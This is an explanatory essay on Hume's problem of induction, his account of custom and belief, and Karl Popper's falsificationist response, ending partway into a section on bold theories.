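# Hume's Problem of Induction: Popper's Falsificationism and the Humean Case for Induction

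## What is Hume's problem of induction?

The problem of induction is to say what, if anything, justifies inferences from things people have observed to things they have not. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–76) gave the problem its classic form by arguing that no reasoning can supply the justification. He first presented the argument in 1739, in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He presented it more fully in 1748, with his best-known example, bread, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the fourth section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*.

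Someone who has eaten bread many times, and been nourished each time, expects another loaf of the same look and texture to nourish them too. Philosophers call this kind of inference, from observed cases to an unobserved one, inductive. In a wider sense, induction covers any inference whose premises do not guarantee its conclusion. An older usage, which goes back to Aristotle, restricts the word to inferences from particular cases to a general law, such as "all bread of this sort nourishes". Hume's problem also covers general laws, but most of his examples concern a single next case, as the Hume scholar Peter Millican observes in his *Introduction* (2007) to the *Enquiry*. Hume himself wrote of "probable" or "moral" reasoning, or of reasoning "concerning matter of fact", and did not use the word "induction" in either sense.

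An inference is deductively valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. "All bread nourishes; this loaf is bread; so this loaf nourishes" is valid even if some bread does not nourish. An inference from an observation can also be deductively valid. An example, adapted from one about Mars in Millican's *Hume's Sceptical Doubts concerning Induction* (2002), is "this loaf is brown and round, so something round is coloured". But the inference from "every loaf eaten so far has nourished" to "the next loaf will nourish" is not valid, because the premise could be true and the next loaf poisonous.

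To justify an inference, in the sense that matters here, is to give a good reason for thinking that its conclusion is true, or at least likely to be true, if its premises are. This is different from explaining why somebody draws the inference. A complete psychological account of why people expect bread to nourish them might not settle whether they have a good reason to expect it. Hume wanted to know what makes past loaves evidence about future loaves at all. He was not asking which inductions are better than others by ordinary standards. Everybody agrees that a thousand loaves are strong evidence and one loaf is weak evidence.

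### Relations of ideas and matters of fact

Hume begins the *Enquiry* version of his argument by dividing the objects of human inquiry into two kinds. Relations of ideas are propositions that thought alone can settle, such as Pythagoras's theorem or the proposition that three times five is half of thirty. They would be true even if there were no triangles in nature, and denying one leads to contradiction. Matters of fact, such as that bread nourishes human beings, depend on how the world happens to be, and their denial is always conceivable. "The sun will not rise tomorrow" is as intelligible as "the sun will rise tomorrow" and implies no contradiction.

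People know some matters of fact through their senses or memory, as when they taste bread or remember eating it yesterday. Hume is interested in how they form beliefs about the rest. He thinks they do so only through the relation of cause and effect. A man believes that his friend is in France because he has had a letter from him. Someone who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people were once there. Both reason from a present effect to an absent cause.

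Hume argues that people learn what causes what only by experience. Adam, with perfect reason but no experience, could not have worked out from the fluidity and transparency of water that it would drown him. When one billiard ball rolls towards another, a hundred different outcomes are conceivable, and nothing in the first ball's motion shows which will occur. We can perceive the colour, weight and consistency of bread, but these do not show what in it feeds the body. Hume calls this unknown feature the bread's "secret powers", though he notes that he is using "power" loosely.

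Hume argues that inspecting an unfamiliar food gives a person not even a slight reason to expect nourishment rather than some other effect. Before experience, he writes in the *Enquiry*, any guess about the effect would be "entirely arbitrary". This supports Millican's view that Hume is not simply demanding certainty here and rejecting anything less.

### The argument

Leah Henderson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, sets out Hume's argument as a series of numbered premises and conclusions. Applied to bread, and with the preliminary point about experience put back in, it goes roughly like this:

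1. The belief that the next loaf will nourish concerns a matter of fact that nobody has yet observed.
2. Only experience can support a belief of that sort.
3. Every inference from experience presupposes the uniformity principle, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
4. Every argument is either demonstrative (it turns on relations of ideas) or probable (it concerns matters of fact).
5. No demonstrative argument establishes the uniformity principle, because a change in the course of nature is conceivable.
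6. No probable argument establishes it, because every probable argument presupposes it and would therefore be circular.
7. So no argument establishes the uniformity principle.
8. So the inference from past loaves to the next loaf does not rest on reasoning.

Most of the weight falls on steps 3, 5 and 6.

Hume states the uniformity principle most fully in the *Treatise*. He writes that if reason led people from the observed to the unobserved, it would rely on the principle that instances they have not experienced must resemble those they have, and that the course of nature stays the same. In the *Enquiry* he says more briefly that the future will be conformable to the past. The bread inference presupposes this principle even if the person making it never thinks of it, because the record of past loaves bears on the next loaf only if they are alike in the relevant way. Without that supposition,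 the record is still accurate, but it supports no conclusion about the next loaf.

Hume argues that the principle cannot be proved by demonstration. A demonstration would have to show that denying the principle is contradictory, but anyone can imagine it being false. Something that otherwise resembled snow might fall from the clouds and taste of salt or burn like fire. Trees might flourish in December and decay in June. A loaf with the familiar colour, weight and crust might poison whoever ate it. These things may never happen, but Hume thinks that our ability to conceive them clearly is enough to defeat any supposed proof that they cannot. Adding the past loaves as a premise does not help, since "every loaf so far has nourished" is consistent with "the next will not".

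Adding the uniformity principle as a premise makes the inference valid. It then follows that the next loaf will nourish if it resembles the earlier ones in the relevant respect. But the eater now needs a reason to believe the added premise, so the problem remains.

Hume argues that experience, the remaining option and most people's first thought, cannot justify induction either. He accepts that relying on the past has worked. For as long as anyone remembers, each day's bread has been like the previous day's. But this record of success is itself a record of the past, so concluding from it that relying on the past will keep working is another inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Anyone who argues this way takes for granted "the very point in question".

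The argument is circular because it relies on induction to get from "reliance on the past has succeeded so far" to "reliance on the past will succeed". Some philosophers think this circle is harmless, since the conclusion is not among the premises. Henderson gives a reason to doubt this, taken from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Imagine an eater who follows the opposite rule and expects the reverse of whatever has usually happened. After a thousand nourishing loaves he predicts that the next will poison him, and he is wrong, as he has been a thousand times before. By his own rule, this record of failure is a strong reason to expect success next time. If the opposite rule can also support itself, the fact that induction does so gives an undecided person no reason to choose it over the other.

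Hume also considers an attempt to avoid this argument by appealing to secret powers. Past loaves nourished, so they must have had a power to nourish; whatever has that power will nourish; so the next loaf will. Hume grants the existence of such powers for the sake of argument, but asks how the eater knows that the next loaf has the same power when only its colour and texture can be observed. If the answer is that loaves with this look have always had the power, the same question arises about that regularity, and so on without end. The problem doesn't depend on a theory of what causes are, because even if nature contains real powers, the eater still has to infer the powers of an uneaten loaf from those of loaves already eaten.

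### Why "probable" does not escape it

A natural objection is that Hume asks for too much. Sensible people don't claim to be certain that the next loaf will nourish them, only that past loaves make it very probable.

Hume's argument already covers claims that are only probable. Following John Locke, he uses "probable" for any reasoning about matters of fact that falls short of demonstration, so someone who retreats from "certainly" to "probably" has moved from step 5 to step 6. Suppose that 990 of the last thousand loaves nourished and ten did not, and that the eater puts the chance that the next loaf will nourish at 99 per cent. The eater can justify expecting the same proportion among uneaten loaves only by supposing that they resemble the eaten ones, which is the uniformity principle again, applied to proportions. Hume concludes in the *Treatise* that the presumption of resemblance cannot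 arise from probability, because probability rests on it.

Hume's problem also remains when we are certain of a conclusion. In a later section of the *Enquiry*, he reserves "probability" for inferences from mixed experience and calls an inference from wholly uniform experience a "proof". One example is the inference that all human beings will die, which he thinks leaves no room for doubt. Millican's *Introduction* makes clear that this does not retract Hume's earlier argument. A person may feel entirely sure that the next loaf will be nourishing without having any better argument for it than before.

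Millican, however, has found a gap in Hume's argument. Step 5 rules out arguments that deliver certainty, and step 6 rules out arguments that draw on experience. Neither step covers an argument that delivers only a probability and draws on no experience of uniformity. Hume seems never to have considered such an argument, and whether there could be one is highly debatable.

The best-known candidate for deriving a high probability from pure mathematics is a formula that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out for draws from an urn. If *n* of the first *N* balls were white, the chance that the next is white is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 2). Applied to bread, the formula means that after a hundred loaves, all nourishing, the chance that the next one nourishes is 101/102, or about 0.99. But this result doesn't come from mathematics alone, because the formula assumes that the loaves are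 independent draws from a single urn with a fixed proportion of good ones, and that every possible proportion is equally likely before the first draw.

The answer is very different if we start by treating every possible sequence of nourishing and harmful loaves as equally likely. After a hundred nourishing loaves, only two sequences of 101 loaves remain, one ending with a nourishing loaf and the other with a harmful one. These are equally likely, so the chance that the next loaf will nourish is one half, as it was before anyone had tasted bread. Both calculations obey the rules of probability, but preferring Laplace's already assumes that the eaten and uneaten loaves have something in common. Anyone who hopes to exploit Millican's gap must therefore defend a starting point without appealing to experience, and Henderson reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that philosophers have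 largely abandoned the search for such a defence.

### What the conclusion leaves open

Hume concludes that inferences from experience are "not founded on reasoning, or any process of the understanding". Millican takes one belief or method to be "founded on" another if it gets its authority from it. If one belief or method gets its authority from another, the second cannot get its authority from the first, even indirectly. The prediction about the loaf gets its authority from experience, and reasoning from experience gets its authority from the uniformity principle, so the uniformity principle cannot get its authority from reasoning from experience. Hume's contemporaries recognised three other kinds of evidence, the senses, immediate intuition and demonstration, and Hume finds that none of these supports the principle either.

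Hume's argument does not imply that the next loaf will fail to nourish, or that it is as likely to poison as to feed, since those are also claims about an unobserved loaf. Nor does it imply that people ought to stop relying on experience. Hume writes that only "a fool or madman" would dispute its authority. He is satisfied on the point as an agent, but as a philosopher he wants to know what the inference rests on. He even allows that the prediction "may justly be inferred" from past cases, and challenges his reader only to produce the chain of reasoning from those cases to the prediction.

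To conclude from "no argument supports the inference" that "the inference is unjustified", we need a further premise, that an inference is justified only if some argument supports it. Henderson includes this premise in her reconstruction, but she notes that the Hume scholars Don Garrett and David Owen think he was explaining how people come to draw the inference, not judging whether they should. Scholars still dispute whether Hume was a sceptic about induction. Whoever is right, a person can accept all eight steps and reject the further premise.

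Two of Hume's supporting considerations, neither of which his circularity argument needs, look more like psychology than like a case against any possible justification. The first is that a child who has burned a hand on a candle keeps away from candles, and nobody thinks the child worked through an argument first. The second is that people expect an outcome more firmly after a hundred cases than after one, though the hundredth case is just like the first. Hume thinks that if reason produced this expectation, one case would have been enough. Millican finds both considerations unconvincing as philosophy, and he seems to be right. A believer in reason can say that infants rely on instinct until they can reason. Elementary statistics explains why a larger sample should count for more, though the explanation rests on assumptions of the kind built into Laplace's urn.

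### Which step to deny

Anyone who thinks the past loaves justify the prediction has to reject a step of the argument or the further premise. Henderson's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers the main attempts to do this.

- Immanuel Kant attacked step 5, by denying that reason without experience can establish only those truths whose denial is a contradiction.
- David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster also attack step 5, since they hold that reason alone licenses an inference to the best explanation, and that the best explanation of so many nourishing loaves is a law that covers the next one.
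- Those who build on the probability theory of Laplace and Thomas Bayes deny that steps 5 and 6 exhaust the possibilities, and look for an argument free of experience that makes the prediction likely without making it certain.
- James Van Cleve and David Papineau attack step 6, on the ground that a rule of inference may properly be used to support itself.
- Samir Okasha and John Norton attack step 3, and replace the single uniformity principle with a separate factual assumption behind each induction.
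- Crispin Wright, taking up a thought of Ludwig Wittgenstein's, attacks the further premise by holding that people are entitled to the uniformity principle without any argument for it.
- Peter Strawson attacks the same premise, because on his view going by the evidence of past cases is simply part of what "reasonable" means.
- Hans Reichenbach attacks it too, with the argument that induction will in the long run find a stable frequency if there is one to find, which is a reason to use it even if nobody can show that its next prediction is likely to be true.

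Karl Popper (1902–94), the Austrian-born philosopher of science, adopted none of these solutions. He accepted that Hume had shown induction cannot be justified, but argued that science can do without it, because scientists can refute theories by observation even though they can never establish them. Hume held, despite his argument, that custom leads people to infer the future from the past whatever philosophers may prove, and that they do well to follow custom with care. Given Hume's argument, should people give up induction or keep it?

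## What did Hume say leads us from past to future?

Hume said that custom, or habit, leads us from past to future, and he doubted that we have any choice about it. In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, the section of the *Enquiry* that follows his argument about bread, he writes that a person convinced that no reasoning supports the inference from past loaves to the next would still draw it. If an argument doesn't produce the inference, then some other principle with at least as much influence over us must produce it, and Hume identifies that principle as custom.

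### How repetition produces a belief

Hume uses "custom" for any inclination to repeat an act that comes from past repetition rather than reasoning. He doesn't claim to know why people have such inclinations, and he suspects that nobody can explain them any further.

To show how custom works, Hume imagines an adult with excellent powers of reasoning who arrives suddenly in the world. The newcomer sees a flame and feels heat, but for all he can tell the two came together by chance. After he has found flame and heat together many times, he expects heat as soon as he sees a flame, though he still has no idea what in the flame produces it. Popper later denied that repetition gives rise to expectations in this way.

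For custom to produce a belief, something must also be present to the senses or memory. The eater who believes that this loaf will nourish him has the loaf on the table. A traveller who finds the ruins of great buildings in a desert concludes that civilised people once lived there, but would never have thought so without the ruins. A reader believes in a distant historical event because of the book in front of him, which a chain of testimony connects to eyewitnesses. Hume says that if nothing in the chain were present to someone's senses or memory, the reasoning would be merely hypothetical, and we could conclude that flames are hot but not that anything hot exists.

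In the *Treatise* section *Of the causes of belief*, Hume tests this account by varying one factor at a time, and calls the results experiments. When he meets something for the first time, he can draw no conclusion from it. When he has met it often, always together with the same second thing, he immediately believes in the second thing on meeting the first. When he merely thinks of the first thing, the thought of the second still comes to him, but he doesn't believe that it exists.

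These are observations of his own mind, and the second is weaker than he supposes. He is sure that no reasoning comes between the impression and the belief because he is never conscious of any. But a few paragraphs later he describes a traveller who stops at the edge of a river because he knows from experience that he would sink and suffocate, yet doesn't recall a single past case. If past experience can affect us without our noticing, perhaps reasoning can too. Hume needs other arguments to rule that out.

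### What makes it a belief

We can imagine a man's head on a horse's body, but we can't make ourselves believe that such a creature ever lived. Hume concludes that belief differs from imagination in how an idea feels. When we believe something, we conceive it in a more lively, firm and steady way, and the idea has more influence on our feelings and actions. He argues that belief can't be a further idea added to the first, because we can combine ideas as we please and could then believe whatever we liked.

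According to Hume, custom supplies this liveliness by transferring it from the thing that is present to the idea it brings to mind. When he hears a friend's voice from the next room, he at once pictures the friend there among the furniture, and this picture has a hold on him that the idea of an enchanted castle lacks. A portrait similarly makes our idea of an absent friend more vivid, though in that case we already believed that the friend existed.

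*Overview of Treatise Book 1 Part 3, Sections 1-10*, a guide on the Hume Texts Online website, separates custom from ordinary association more sharply than the *Treatise* does. A painting of Salisbury Cathedral might make someone think of the cathedral, the nearby river, or the painter, John Constable, but custom doesn't allow this variety. When Hume throws dry wood on a fire, he immediately expects the flame to grow. He compares such beliefs to the love we feel for people who treat us well, which reasoning can neither produce nor prevent.

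Hume had trouble with the word "lively", because a good poem can be more vivid than a dull history, though the reader believes the history and not the poem. He conceded this in additions to the *Treatise* in 1740, and admitted that he was at a loss for words to describe the feeling of belief. Falkenstein, in *The psychology and epistemology of Hume's account of probable reasoning*, suggests that the feeling is mainly evidence of a set of dispositions to attend to the thing believed, to care about it, and to act accordingly. This seems an improvement, since a reader can weep over a novel without being disposed to act as if its events were real.

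### A thousand cases and one

Hume's evidence that custom leads us from past to future is that people draw an inference from a thousand cases that they don't draw from one. Nobody who had seen only one body move when another struck it, he says, could infer that every body will move when struck. After many collisions we expect it without hesitation, even though the later collisions are just like the first.

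Hume argues that reason can't explain why repeated experience leads us to expect one event to follow another. A geometer draws the same conclusions from one circle as from all the circles in the universe. If a collision gave us a reason to expect the next one to go the same way, we could find that reason the first time, because a thousand identical collisions contain nothing that the first didn't. Habits do grow stronger with repetition, so Hume attributes the expectation to custom.

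The circles are a fair comparison for only one kind of reasoning. Statistical reasoning does treat a thousand cases differently from one, as Millican's objection brought out, so the contrast doesn't show on its own that reason plays no part. Falkenstein treats Hume's case for custom as an inference to the best explanation. Hume's negative argument could at most show that reasoning doesn't produce the inference. Something other than habit might still produce it, so the case for custom depends on its explaining the facts better than its rivals do.

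### How one experiment can be enough

The fact that adults often learn from a single case looks awkward for Hume. Suppose a woman eats an unfamiliar berry on an empty stomach and is violently ill within the hour. She won't eat another, though one berry cannot have given her a habit.

Hume replies in the *Treatise* that although she has had only one experience of this berry, she has had "many millions" that convince her of a general principle: like objects in like circumstances produce like effects. Custom established that principle long ago, and she uses it to connect the berry with the illness, though that connection is not itself habitual. Hume adds that the experiment must be careful. If she had also eaten some doubtful mushrooms that morning, she couldn't have told which food made her ill.

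The general habit makes an adult very different from the newcomer with the flame. In *Of the probability of causes*, Hume says that belief at first grows gradually, with the first instance having little or no force, but that no mature person still learns this way. Adults who hesitate after one clear case do so because they have often met exceptions, not because they need more repetitions. His claim that no one could generalise from a single collision must therefore be about a person who has not yet acquired the general habit.

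The principle about like objects is also narrower than the uniformity principle, as the *Overview* points out in a note. If nature had always been chaotic, no one would have come to believe that like objects produce like effects. But people could still suppose that the future will resemble the past, and so expect more chaos.

Falkenstein concludes that once people hold a general principle about causes, they can state it and argue from it, which is easy to miss in Hume's slogans. The woman can reason that like causes have like effects and that this berry made her ill, so the next would too. Hume wrote that all inferences from experience are "effects of custom, not of reasoning", but her inference is reasoning. Custom acts one step earlier, by making her accept the principle.

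### Mixed experience

Flames have always been hot, but many causes are less reliable. In *Of Probability*, the sixth section of the *Enquiry*, Hume observes that rhubarb, a common laxative in the eighteenth century, doesn't always work, and that opium doesn't send everybody to sleep. In such cases people expect the usual result, but with less than full confidence.

Hume thinks exceptions can weaken belief in two ways. The simpler is that they weaken the habit itself, so the mind moves less readily from cause to effect. But he thinks people seldom rely on this. More often they deliberately recall the cases on each side and weigh them, and he has to explain how this weighing produces a belief of a certain strength.

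Hume's example is a port where, over many years, nineteen of every twenty ships that left have come back. If twenty ships are leaving today, the observer carries the past over to the future and expects nineteen to return and one to be lost. A question about one particular ship is harder, because that ship will either return or be lost.

Hume says the observer's general habit of expecting the future to be like the past is at full strength, but past voyages have ended differently, so its force divides equally among images of twenty of them. Nineteen are images of a ship coming home, which merge into one vivid idea, and the twentieth is an image of a wreck. Since the ship can't both return and sink, the opposing forces cancel as far as they can, and the observer believes in the ship's return with the force that remains.

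Hume doesn't put a number on the result. Falkenstein does so for a similar case, a crate of a dozen eggs of which one is always rotten. Eleven parts less one leaves ten, so the belief that a given egg is sound has ten-twelfths of full strength. By the same arithmetic, the belief that the ship will return has a strength of

19/20 − 1/20 = 18/20 = 0.9.

The ordinary probability of its return is 19/20, or 0.95. This probability and Hume's strength of belief are on different scales, so they don't conflict. Probability runs from 0 for the impossible to 1 for the certain, with an even chance at 0.5. Hume's strength of belief is zero at an even chance, because the two sides cancel. If *p* is the proportion of cases on the more common side, the strength is 2*p* − 1. If only fifteen ships in twenty had returned, the probability would be 0.75, but the strength of belief would be 0.5, halfway between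 indifference and certainty.

The account leaves out the number of voyages and uses only the proportion that were safe, so three safe voyages out of four would produce as strong a belief as 750 out of a thousand. Laplace's formula does distinguish the two cases, and gives the next voyage a chance of about 0.67 of being safe in the first and 0.75 in the second. Most people would surely be warier after four voyages than after a thousand, and Hume's own remark that belief grows with each new instance suggests that they should be.

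Hume himself raises a different difficulty. People prefer the side with 10,001 cases to the side with 10,000, though nobody could feel so small a difference in liveliness. He says they follow a general rule, extending to large sums what they learned from feeling the difference between two guineas and three.

Hume thinks that feeling must play a part in our expectations because calculation alone can't explain them. In *Of the probability of chances*, he considers a die with one figure on four sides and another on two. The first figure is more likely to come up, but if "more likely" only means that more sides bear it, this repeats what we already knew about the die and doesn't explain why anyone expects that figure on the next throw. Hume thinks that custom and the imagination turn the count into an expectation, and the *Treatise* even calls all probable reasoning "nothing but a species of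 sensation". That exaggerates his own view, since four sections later he describes people recalling and weighing evidence.

In the *Enquiry*, Hume keeps the principle that people transfer past results to the future in the proportions in which they occurred, but he explains much less about how they do so. He attributes the resulting belief to "an inexplicable contrivance of nature" and offers the merging of images only as a partial explanation.

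If belief depends on liveliness, some experiences will probably influence people more than they should, and Falkenstein notes that Hume accepted this. A shipwreck last week affects people more than one ten years ago because the memory is fresher, although it is no better as evidence. Hume said that philosophers reject this influence. Falkenstein explains that they can do so because experience also teaches people rules for judging causes, which they can use to correct their first impressions, though not always successfully. The fact that the theory predicts this error counts in its favor as a description of how people form beliefs.

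### Infants, animals and instinct

Hume had already pointed to the child who avoids candles after one burn, and he finds a wider range of cases in animals. In *Of the Reason of Animals*, the ninth section of the *Enquiry*, he describes a horse that has learned what height it can jump and won't try a higher fence. An old greyhound leaves the tiring part of the chase to the younger dogs and places itself where the hare will double back. A dog learns to answer to its name, which is an arbitrary sound. The *Treatise* section of the same name includes a case in which the experience changes. If a beating follows one signal for a while and then a different one, a dog changes its expectation to match.

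Hume says that any argument that nature is uniform would be hard enough to occupy a philosopher of genius, so none of these animals can have worked one out. Custom must therefore produce their expectations. People form expectations in the same circumstances and with the same results, so he concludes that custom produces theirs too, including those of philosophers in daily life.

This is an argument from analogy, and therefore itself an induction. Hume can use it without circularity because he is explaining why people make inductions, not trying to prove that they are right to. It is still open to an objection like Millican's about infants, that adults might come to do by reasoning what they once did by instinct. The greyhound shows that learning from experience doesn't require reasoning, but a physician comparing two treatments may still be reasoning, and Hume agrees that the physician is.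 In a long note he explains why people learn so much more than animals, and some people more than others, although custom works on all of them. They differ in memory and attention, in how long a chain of consequences they can follow, and in how well they separate the circumstance that matters from the rest. People also learn from others' experience through books and conversation.

Hume ends the section by comparing this ability with what people more readily call instinct. A bird knows how to incubate its eggs without having learned it. A man avoids fire only because he has felt its heat, but nobody taught him to expect the same from the next fire, and in Hume's view he could not have reasoned his way to that expectation. Hume therefore calls learning from experience "a species of instinct or mechanical power" that people share with animals.

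## How did Popper propose to do without induction?

Hume attributed our inferences from past to future to instinct, because he could find no reasoning to support them. Karl Popper thought that science doesn't need such inferences. On his account, scientists guess a theory rather than infer it from observations, deduce from it what they should observe, and give it up if they observe something else. This procedure uses only deductive reasoning, and Hume's argument about induction doesn't apply to deduction.

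Popper set out his proposal in a German book of 1934, published in English in 1959 as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He begins it with an argument close to Hume's.

### A principle that needs another principle

Popper writes that people are not justified in concluding that all swans are white, however many white swans they have seen. To justify that conclusion, he argues, they would need a principle of induction, a statement that would put the inference into a logically acceptable form. Hans Reichenbach had written that science needs such a principle, since without it nobody could tell scientific theories from "the fanciful and arbitrary creations of the poet's mind". Popper asks why anyone should accept it.

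The principle of induction can't be a truth of logic. If it were, inductive inferences would simply be deductive ones and there would be no problem to solve. Its denial is therefore consistent, and a defender has to appeal to something besides logic. If he appeals to experience and says that the principle has worked well so far, he is inferring a universal statement, like "all swans are white", from particular cases. To justify that inference he needs a higher-order principle of induction, then another to support that one, and so on without end. Kant tried to stop this regress by declaring the principle valid independently of experience, but Popper thought he had failed. Popper also thought it didn't help to claim that induction makes its conclusions only probable, because the defender would then need a principle about probabilities and a reason to accept it.

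Norton's *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* traces the argument to Popper's drafts from between 1930 and 1933, in which Popper builds up the series level by level. Natural laws generalise about particular events. A first-order principle of induction generalises about natural laws; it might state, for instance, that a regularity which has held in many varied cases holds in all. A second-order principle generalises about first-order principles, and so on.

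Norton also explains why Popper preferred to charge induction with an infinite regress rather than with circularity. Bertrand Russell had examined the contradictions that can arise when sentences refer to themselves, as in "this sentence is false", and had proposed a language that excludes such sentences. Popper worried that critics would attribute a charge of circularity to the same defect and dismiss it, which they could not do with an infinite regress.

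Hume uses both forms. His main argument in the *Treatise* is the circle, and the regress comes three paragraphs later, in his reply to the appeal to secret powers. There he says that each answer from experience prompts "a new question of the same kind, even in infinitum". When Popper quotes this passage in a later lecture, he leaves out the powers and reads it as a general argument against justifying induction by experience. That seems fair, since the argument works with or without powers. But Hume's regress keeps returning to the same question, while each answer in Popper's own regress introduces a more general principle.

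This difference matters to anyone who, like Van Cleve and Papineau, thinks that a rule of inference may support itself. They can reply to Popper that they need no second-order principle, because the first-order principle applies to itself. Popper's regress then becomes Hume's circle, and the dispute is again about whether the circle is harmless. So the regress probably adds no force to Hume's argument, since it is the form that argument takes if no principle may apply to itself.

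### One black swan

Reichenbach and Russell also accepted Hume's argument, but both looked for a way to keep induction. Popper instead asked what scientists could do without it. His answer starts from the fact that one black swan refutes the universal statement that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it.

The inference from the black swan has a form that logicians call *modus tollens*:

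- If *t*, then *p*.
- Not *p*.
- So not *t*.

Here *t* stands for a theory together with the particular facts needed to deduce a prediction from it, and *p* stands for the prediction. If all swans are white and this bird is a swan, then this bird is white. The bird is not white, so those two premises can't both be true. Anyone who accepts that the bird is a swan must conclude that the law is false. The inference requires no assumption about whether unobserved swans resemble observed ones.

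Somebody who wanted to establish the law from white swans would have to reason like this:

- If *t*, then *p*.
- *p*.
- So *t*.

This form is invalid. If all swans are white, the next one will be white. Even if it is, there may be a black swan further down the river. Observing more white swans makes *p* longer but doesn't change the form, so the argument is still invalid.

Popper makes the contrast clearer by rewriting laws of nature as prohibitions. The conservation of energy becomes "there is no perpetual motion machine", and the swan law becomes "there is no swan that isn't white". To verify such a prohibition, a person would have to search the whole universe, past and future, but a single exception would refute it. Statements that something exists can be verified this way but not refuted. One black swan proves that there are black swans, but no search, however long, could show that there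 are none anywhere.

Popper therefore admits that the logic itself is symmetrical. The asymmetry arises because scientists test theories against reports of particular events, and such reports can refute laws but never verify them. He calls the refutation of a law the only strictly deductive inference that goes in the "inductive direction", from particular statements to universal ones.

People can use this deduction to reject the law only after they accept the report of a black swan. Popper grants that they would be slow to give up a successful law over a single black bird, and might well suspect that it wasn't a swan. Whether they can settle such doubts without induction is a serious question for his view, but it doesn't affect the validity of the argument.

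### What observation can justify

In the first chapter of *Objective Knowledge* (1972), Popper restated Hume's problem as three questions about theories. Hume had asked about reasoning from observed instances to unobserved ones. Popper preferred to ask about laws because he held that an instance is always an instance of some law, and he also wanted to take counterinstances into account.

Popper first asks whether true observation reports can ever justify the claim that a universal theory is true, and he agrees with Hume that they can't. He then asks whether they can justify the claim either that a theory is true or that it is false. He answers yes, because true reports sometimes justify the claim that a theory is false. Finally, he asks whether they can justify preferring some competing theories to others with regard to truth or falsity. He answers that they sometimes can, if we are lucky,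 because they may refute some of the competitors and not the rest. Someone looking for a true theory has a reason to prefer one that may be true to one that is false.

Popper gives an example from astronomy in *The Problem of Induction* (which combines pieces from 1953 and 1974). If astronomers accept observations that contradict Kepler's laws of planetary motion but not Newton's theory, and others that contradict Newton's theory but not Einstein's, they can say that Kepler's and Newton's theories are false, while Einstein's may be true or false. Russell had feared that if nobody could answer Hume, there would be no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity, and a lunatic who thought he was a poached egg would be wrong only because he was in a minority. Popper replies that the lunatic's theory may be easy to refute by observation, while the scientist's has withstood severe tests.

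That is a good answer to Russell, but it supports only a limited preference. It gives people a reason to drop Kepler's laws but no reason to think that Einstein's theory is true. It also doesn't help them choose between two theories that no observation has yet contradicted. A lunatic who altered his theory a little after each refutation would always have an unrefuted theory, so Popper needs something besides logic to object to him.

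### Guessing and testing

In Popper's method, a scientist proposes a theory to solve a problem, deduces predictions from it, and compares them with the results of experiments. If a prediction fails, the scientist rejects the theory and tries to think of a better one. If it succeeds, the scientist keeps the theory for the time being and looks for a harder test. Popper calls a theory that has stood up to severe tests "corroborated", a term that describes only how it has done so far.

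The tests are the same wherever a theory came from, whether a scientist thought of it while looking at swans or in a dream. Popper didn't think there was any logical procedure for having new ideas, and he left the question of how people get them to psychology.

Popper wanted the tests to be hard. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* he advises scientists to test a new theory on predictions that don't follow from the theory they currently accept, and above all on those that contradict it. Hume thought that seeing a thousand white swans strengthens a habit of expecting swans to be white, whereas Popper treated each new swan as another chance to find an exception. Someone testing the law seriously will therefore do better to visit another continent than to go back to the same pond.

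Popper took his model of a severe test from Einstein. Popper (1957), in *Science*, the printed version of a lecture he gave at Cambridge in 1953, recalls how the eclipse observations of 1919 thrilled him and his fellow students in Vienna. According to Einstein's theory of gravitation, the sun attracts light, so stars that appear close to the sun should look slightly farther from it than usual. The sun's glare normally hides these stars, but Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed them during a total eclipse, and astronomers could measure the shift by comparing the plates with photographs of the same stars at night. The risk Einstein took impressed Popper. Einstein had predicted something that nobody would have expected without his theory, and if the shift had been absent, the theory would have been false. Popper concedes in a note that this is a slight overstatement, because on one older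 view of light, classical physics yields about half the effect.

He compared this with his experience of Alfred Adler, the Viennese psychologist, whom he had helped in his work with working-class children. Popper once told him about a child who didn't seem to fit his theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, though he had never seen the child, and said he could be sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper answered that his experience had presumably now become "thousand-and-one-fold". In Popper's view, Adler could have explained anything a person might do. On Adler's theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, while a man who dies trying to save the child feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to rescue it. Adler's many successful explanations therefore gave his theory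 very little support, because no case could have counted against it.

This led Popper to propose that a theory belongs to science only if some conceivable observation could refute it. He reached that view, which became much of his answer to Hume, in the winter of 1919–20. He took up the problem of induction only in 1923, and needed about five more years to see fully how the two were connected. In an interview that Norton quotes, Popper later said he would never have arrived at his views without Einstein. Norton doubts that Einstein shared them, since Einstein used whatever method suited the problem and had no special attachment to falsification. If Norton is right, Einstein's success is weaker evidence for Popper's method than Popper supposed, though the method could still be sound.

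A person can always keep a theory by adding an assumption to explain away a failed prediction, changing a definition, or refusing to believe the observation. Popper admits that logic permits all this, but he forbids it by a rule of method. *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* (2020), which defends his view, states the rule as allowing a revision only if it solves some problem besides the one that prompted it. Popper can use this rule against the lunatic with the ever-changing theory. But the rule is a decision about how to do science, as Popper acknowledges. He defends his proposals by their consequences and hopes that people who share his aims will accept them.

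Norton thinks Popper's was the most responsible reaction to Hume's problem in the 1930s, but that it fails as an account of science. He points to Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species*, which uses the word "prediction" only seven times. Darwin argued that his theory explained several large classes of facts so well that it could hardly be false. Popper doesn't allow this inference from observed facts to the truth of a theory. A follower of Popper could reply that many of Darwin's facts might have turned out otherwise, so his theory had survived a good many tests, and that Darwin had no right to conclude anything more. Whether this reply is fair depends on whether scientists are entitled to conclusions like Darwin's, which Hume's argument puts in doubt. Still, Popper's view has the awkward consequence that all the evidence biologists have gives them grounds for preferring Darwin's theory to its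 refuted rivals, but none for thinking it true.

### Why he prefers bold theories

Popper holds that the more a theory rules out, the more it tells us about the world and the more ways there are to refute it. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" can never turn out false, but it tells us nothing about the weather. "It will rain here tomorrow" is informative because it rules out a dry day, and for the same reason it may turn out false. If we aimed only to avoid error, we would therefore do best to say very little.

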